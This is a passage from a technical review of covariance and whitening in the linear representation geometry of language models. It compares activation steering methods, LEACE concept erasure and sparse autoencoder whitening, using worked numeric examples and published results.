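where β is the probe and Cov_λ(γ) weights each token by its current probability. This is the map Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ with a covariance that changes at every step. It runs into trouble when the model is confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, the covariance contains no variation between male and female words, and the equation has no solution. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the equation solvable but means that the result depends on the choice of coordinates again.

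Dual steering was tested on Gemma-3-4B with contexts from web text, for concepts such as the change from a verb's base form to its third-person form. For a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", it moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the probe directly moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. In these tests and in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering changed other probabilities less.

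Direct addition also did well in some cases, mostly when the direction was a difference of average context vectors. Such a difference is already a displacement, so adding it involves no mismatch. Even then, direct addition sometimes changed the order of the unrelated tokens more than dual steering did. Park and colleagues compared dual steering only with direct addition, not with the fixed map Cov(γ)⁻¹, so it is unknown how much of the gain a single whitening matrix would have produced.

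### Identity against whitened geometry

Nguyen and Leng compared ordinary and whitened geometry directly in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They start from pairs of prompts with and without a property and take the difference vᵢ between the activations of each pair. They assume that a matrix Ψ maps these differences into a space where their directions cluster around the true concept direction, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on a sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the concept direction, translated back into activations, is

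Σ vᵢ / |Ψvᵢ|, summed over all pairs.

The method is called SAND. Its ordinary version uses the identity for Ψ, and its whitened version uses Cov(γ)^(1/2), the transform for context vectors that goes with the causal inner product.

In this formula, Ψ affects only the lengths, since Ψ⁻¹ undoes it everywhere else. The result is always a weighted average of the raw differences, so whitening can change only how much each pair counts, though this can still matter. With differences (3, 0) and (0, 1) and unembedding variances of 100 and 1, the ordinary version gives (1, 1) and the whitened version gives (0.1, 1).

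The two versions gave nearly the same directions in Nguyen and Leng's experiments, which used six questions with right and wrong answers for truthfulness, and 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, for utility. Both versions were also close to the plain average of the differences, especially in the middle to final layers. The first principal component was much less similar to them.

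The two versions are similar because the singular values of the unembedding matrices in the LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters lie in a narrow range. These values are the square roots of the variances up to a constant, so Cov(γ)^(1/2) stretches all differences by about the same factor. This confirms Park and colleagues' suspicion that LLaMA-2's unembedding covariance is nearly isotropic, and it makes LLaMA-2 poorly suited to testing the effect of whitening. Nguyen and Leng attribute the match with the plain average to anisotropy, because activations cluster in a narrow cone. But the shared offset that produces such a cone cancels when activations are subtracted. A simpler explanation is that the differences have similar lengths, in which case dividing each by its length would hardly change the average.

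Nguyen and Leng also used SAND to judge answers to multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its accuracy averaged 62.3% over three LLaMA-2 chat models, against 60.7% for a principal component. On five other question sets, SAND gained between 0.3 and 5 points. The tables don't show which geometry SAND used, so these results only compare averaging with principal components.

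In a repeat of the king-to-queen test in the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, SAND shifted the log-odds in the right direction for gender and capital letters, while the principal component shifted them in the wrong direction. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a wrong sign could explain both reversals.

### Steering in the middle layers

Most steering is done in layers where the unembedding argument gives no guarantee. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. Nothing in those middle layers corresponds directly to Cov(γ), so researchers use the activation covariance Σ instead, which plays a different role.

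Adding the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ to an activation is usually a mistake, even though it is the better probe. In the example with Σ = diag(100, 1), adding δ = (6, 1) moves the activation by 0.6 standard deviations along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Adding a vector of the same length along (0.06, 1) moves it by about 6 standard deviations along the second coordinate, far outside the range later layers were trained on. This may be one reason why, in a result Nguyen and Leng cite, the weights of trained probes steered truthfulness much worse than differences of averages did.

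Multiplying a probe w by Σ turns it into a displacement. For w = (0.06, 1), Σw is (6, 1), the original difference of means δ. Σw gives the average change in activations as the probe's score rises. The multiplication needs no inverse, so it doesn't amplify errors in the smallest variances. If the probe was heavily penalised, though, Σw won't equal δ exactly, because the penalty changed the probe's weights.

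A difference of averages can still be a bad steering vector if the two groups of texts also differ in topic or style. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use second-order statistics to remove such confounds without whitening. They collect activations for many concepts at once and measure the target's average as a displacement from the mean of all the concept averages. For each concept c, they compute a scatter matrix S_c, which combines the variance within the concept and its squared distance from the common centre. They then form

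A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts)

and keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are directions along which the target's activations lie far from the centre and the others' don't. The steering vector is the displacement projected onto them.

Suppose every concept has a scatter of 100 along the first coordinate, while along the second the target has a scatter of 26 and the others have 1. With r = 1, A is diag(0, 25), and projecting a displacement of (5, 5) onto its top eigenvector gives (0, 5). Dividing by variances would also shrink the first coordinate, but it would enlarge any direction with a tiny variance. The projection only removes parts of the displacement.

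In a controlled test, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training texts for ten concepts from a single topic. The centred displacement then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.54, close to the 0.58 they got by deleting the known topic direction.

They then tested the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, at layer 15 or 21. In Gemma-2-9B, the scores were as follows, out of 2 for AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards topics, and out of 100 for the rest:

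| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Projection, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Projection, k and r tuned per concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned projection beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and test. The 23 human raters ranked the methods they compared in the same order as the automatic judge. Part of the projection's lead comes from tuning, since it has two settings that the difference of means lacks. With both settings fixed, it fell slightly behind the difference of means on personality traits. On AxBench, a plain instruction in the prompt still worked best.

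This is good evidence that covariance information helps steering in the middle layers. But Xenos and colleagues did not include Σ⁻¹δ or any other whitened vector in the comparison, so they measured the gain only for their projection.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes activations so that no linear probe can recover a property from them any better than by always giving the same answer. For a property with two values, it's enough to make the two class averages equal. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives the smallest edit that does this. The method centres and whitens the activation, projects out the directions that correlate with the property, and then undoes the whitening. For two classes with difference of means δ, its formula reduces to

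x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. The formula uses both versions of the concept. It measures the concept with the discriminant probe Σ⁻¹δ and removes it along the displacement δ.

The more common edit, x − δ · δᵀ(x − μ)/(δᵀδ), both measures and removes the concept along δ. It also makes the class averages equal, but it changes the vectors more. With within-class variances of 100 and 1 and δ = (6, 1), it changes them by an average squared distance of 107, out of a total variance of 110, while LEACE changes them by 36. The common edit removes nearly everything along the high-variance coordinate, most of which has nothing to do with the concept.

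The dispute about inner products also does not affect erasure. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same eraser is optimal whether one measures the size of the edit by ordinary distance or by distance after whitening. A linear change of coordinates does not change the eraser's effect either, because δ and Σ transform together.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary erasure by steering is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The two-class formula suggests a weaker condition on the covariance, since the edits agree whenever Σ⁻¹δ is parallel to δ, meaning that δ lies along a principal component. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in real activations.

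Nonlinear classifiers can still find a concept after LEACE has removed the linear information about it, and whitening doesn't prevent this. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore adds a second stage that trains a projection to match the classes' full distributions. The first stage is still necessary because approximately matched distributions can have different means. It uses an orthogonalised version of LEACE so that the combined edit remains an orthogonal projection. The edit is then no longer the smallest possible, since for two classes the orthogonal projection that removes a single direction is the ordinary one along δ.

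### Whitening before sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features by minimising the squared error between each activation and its reconstruction. In the raw space, high-variance directions dominate this error. If the autoencoder misses 10% of the variance along each of two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, the first adds 10 to the error and the second 0.1. After whitening, both add 0.1, so a feature that explains a given share of the variance along either coordinate reduces the error by the same amount.

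Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, applied PCA whitening to activations before training two common kinds of sparse autoencoder, across several model architectures, dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, whitening improved sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few features, and the separation of concepts into different features. Reconstruction got slightly worse. They attribute the gains to easier optimisation, because whitening removes correlations between inputs.

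The loss in reconstruction is expected if the benchmark measures error in the raw space, since the whitened autoencoder minimises a different error. Low reconstruction error on raw activations is weak evidence that the features are good, because a dictionary can achieve it by representing a few dominant directions well. Whitening also changes the cosines between features, so a matching rule such as the 0.7 cutoff from the first section would pair features differently before and after the dictionary is mapped back to the raw space.
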